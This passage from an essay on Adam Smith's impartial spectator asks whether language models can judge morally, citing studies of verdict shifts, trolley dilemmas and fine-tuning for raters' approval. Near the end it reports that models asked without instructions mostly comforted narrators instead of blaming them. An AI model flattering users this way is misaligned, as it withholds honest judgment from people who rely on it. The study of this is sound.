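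The shift from "I" to "the main person" can't explain all of this, because retellings that kept the first person still changed 21% of verdicts, compared with 27% for the third person. The retellings also removed the forum's habits of speech, which the models may have been relying on. Whatever the cause, the same model could reach different verdicts on two honest accounts of the same theft, one in the clerk's own words and one in the trustees' minutes.

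### Sympathy, one step at a time

Smith's spectator imagines a person's situation, comes to feel something, and compares that feeling with the person's own. Language models may be able to do some of this without feeling anything.

Language models can already describe a situation from someone's point of view. Given the clerk's letter, a model can work out what a parent in that position fears, and what a pensioner on a small income might give up to save £40. It could also handle Smith's cases in which we feel something on behalf of a person who doesn't feel it. For a pensioner who never noticed the theft, the model would have to predict what an informed stranger would feel rather than what the pensioner feels. Prediction is enough if imagining a situation only means getting these details right, but for Smith, imagining our brother on the rack also makes us feel a little of what he feels.

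A model without feelings can't take that second step, although its responses can read as if it had. Neuman and colleagues found that models' responses sometimes included statements that they would feel concern or guilt, and elsewhere included statements that they had no emotions. They suggest asking whether the emotional words change the model's decision or are only added to a decision reached in another way. Even if the words do change the decision, that wouldn't meet Smith's requirement. Emotional wording can alter a model's verdict, and so can some of its internal states, but to count as sympathy, such a state would have to be felt and be a weaker version of what the clerk or the pensioners feel.

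The comparison could be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model estimates the clerk's fear at 9 out of 10 and predicts that an informed stranger who imagined the clerk's situation would feel fear at 7. It estimates a pensioner's anger at 6 and predicts that the stranger, imagining the pensioner's situation, would also feel anger at 6. The model can then derive the stranger's verdict that the fear is a little excessive and the anger is proper. If the estimates are accurate, Smith's spectator would have given the same verdict.

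There is some evidence that models can copy such verdicts. Neuman and colleagues asked the eight models whether they would push someone in front of a runaway trolley to save five other people. Six refused, although seven were willing to pull a lever that would also kill one person to save five. Psychologists have linked people's reluctance to push to emotion. Neuman and colleagues think the models had learned how people regard the use of personal force, since a model has no body with which to recoil. (The dilemma is so famous that the models may also have been repeating a textbook.)

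Even so, the model's answer would only be a report that somebody else would approve. Smith's spectator approves of the pensioner's anger by sharing it, but the model has no anger of its own. We can approve of a stranger's grief without feeling it at the time, but only because we would feel it if we stopped to picture it. A model without feelings would not feel the grief even if it spent longer on the case.

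In familiar cases the trustees could ignore this difference, because an accurate report of what a fair stranger would feel is as useful to them as the stranger. The difference matters more if most of the available strangers are wrong. A model trained on what slaveholders wrote might have predicted their reactions perfectly. Its training data might also have shown that people who learn more about a despised group often come to resent how others treat it, and the model might have used that pattern to predict a better-informed reaction. But someone would first have to ask for that reaction instead of the usual one, and nobody could check the prediction until someone like John Newton, who could react to the captives differently from his neighbours, actually had the feeling.

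The desire to deserve approval belongs mainly to the person being judged. On Smith's account, it leads people to imagine a spectator and listen to it. A model that only advises the clerk does not need this desire if the clerk has it, but a model with a conscience of its own would need it.

Fine-tuning looks a little like the way people acquire a conscience. In *The Fair and Impartial Spectator*, Vernon Smith describes growing up as gradually adjusting our behaviour to follow rules that other people approve of. Developers likewise adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer. But a rater who has the facts wrong may reward a wrong answer, and Neuman notes that a system trained for raters' approval need not be just. The boy in Ben-Moshe's example came to dislike being praised for his brother's drawing. Developers could train a model to turn down such praise, perhaps every time. The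 model would then behave as the boy does, but prediction alone wouldn't make it feel disappointed by the praise.

### Judging and being judged

Even a very good artificial spectator might do harm if people stopped using their own. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, an essay on Smith and AI, argues that the spectator has to be internal because its work is our own effort to see ourselves from outside. Someone who asks ChatGPT what they should do skips that effort. The essay compares this to trying to get stronger by sending someone else to the gym, and warns that people could lose the ability to make moral judgments and only receive them.

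One of its examples is a small child who asks, "Why can't I take my friend's toy if he has two?" An AI could probably explain property and fairness better than a tired parent, but the parent has to think about what fairness means to this child, and both learn from the attempt. The essay accepts asking an AI why the ocean is salty, or using one to shorten six hours of lessons to two and leave more time for conversation. It objects to judges leaving sentencing to an algorithm, because they would no longer struggle with the cases that teach them to judge.

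The essay offers examples of people deferring to technology, such as drivers who follow bad directions, but no evidence that asking a model about one quarrel makes anyone worse at judging the next. The best reply comes from Smith's own theory. As Frazer points out, Smith's spectators are more often real than imaginary, and people develop an inner judge because outsiders have already judged them. An outside judge may therefore help to form the inner one. Suppose everyone in the clerk's office borrows from the funds they manage and thinks nothing of it. A model could describe how this looks to a pensioner, as a frank stranger would, and the clerk might imagine the pensioner's view unaided the next time. This is close to what Tomczak had in mind, and it would be most valuable to people whose neighbours all share the same bias.

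The reply assumes that the model behaves like one of Smith's strangers, who steady us because they sympathise less than our friends do. Language models may be too indulgent for this. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked four models to pick a verdict from a list, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases. When they gave the models the same stories with no instructions, much as an ordinary user might, the figure fell to about 9%, and most replies offered support and practical advice. The second figure is rough because another model inferred a verdict from each reply, but the difference is large. Such a model would probably comfort a clerk who told it about the daughter's illness.

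Users can ask for a franker answer, but those who don't recognise their own bias have no reason to. Tomczak expects people to seek a second opinion when they do recognise it. By contrast, a pensioner who has found out about the missing £40 will tell the clerk without being asked.
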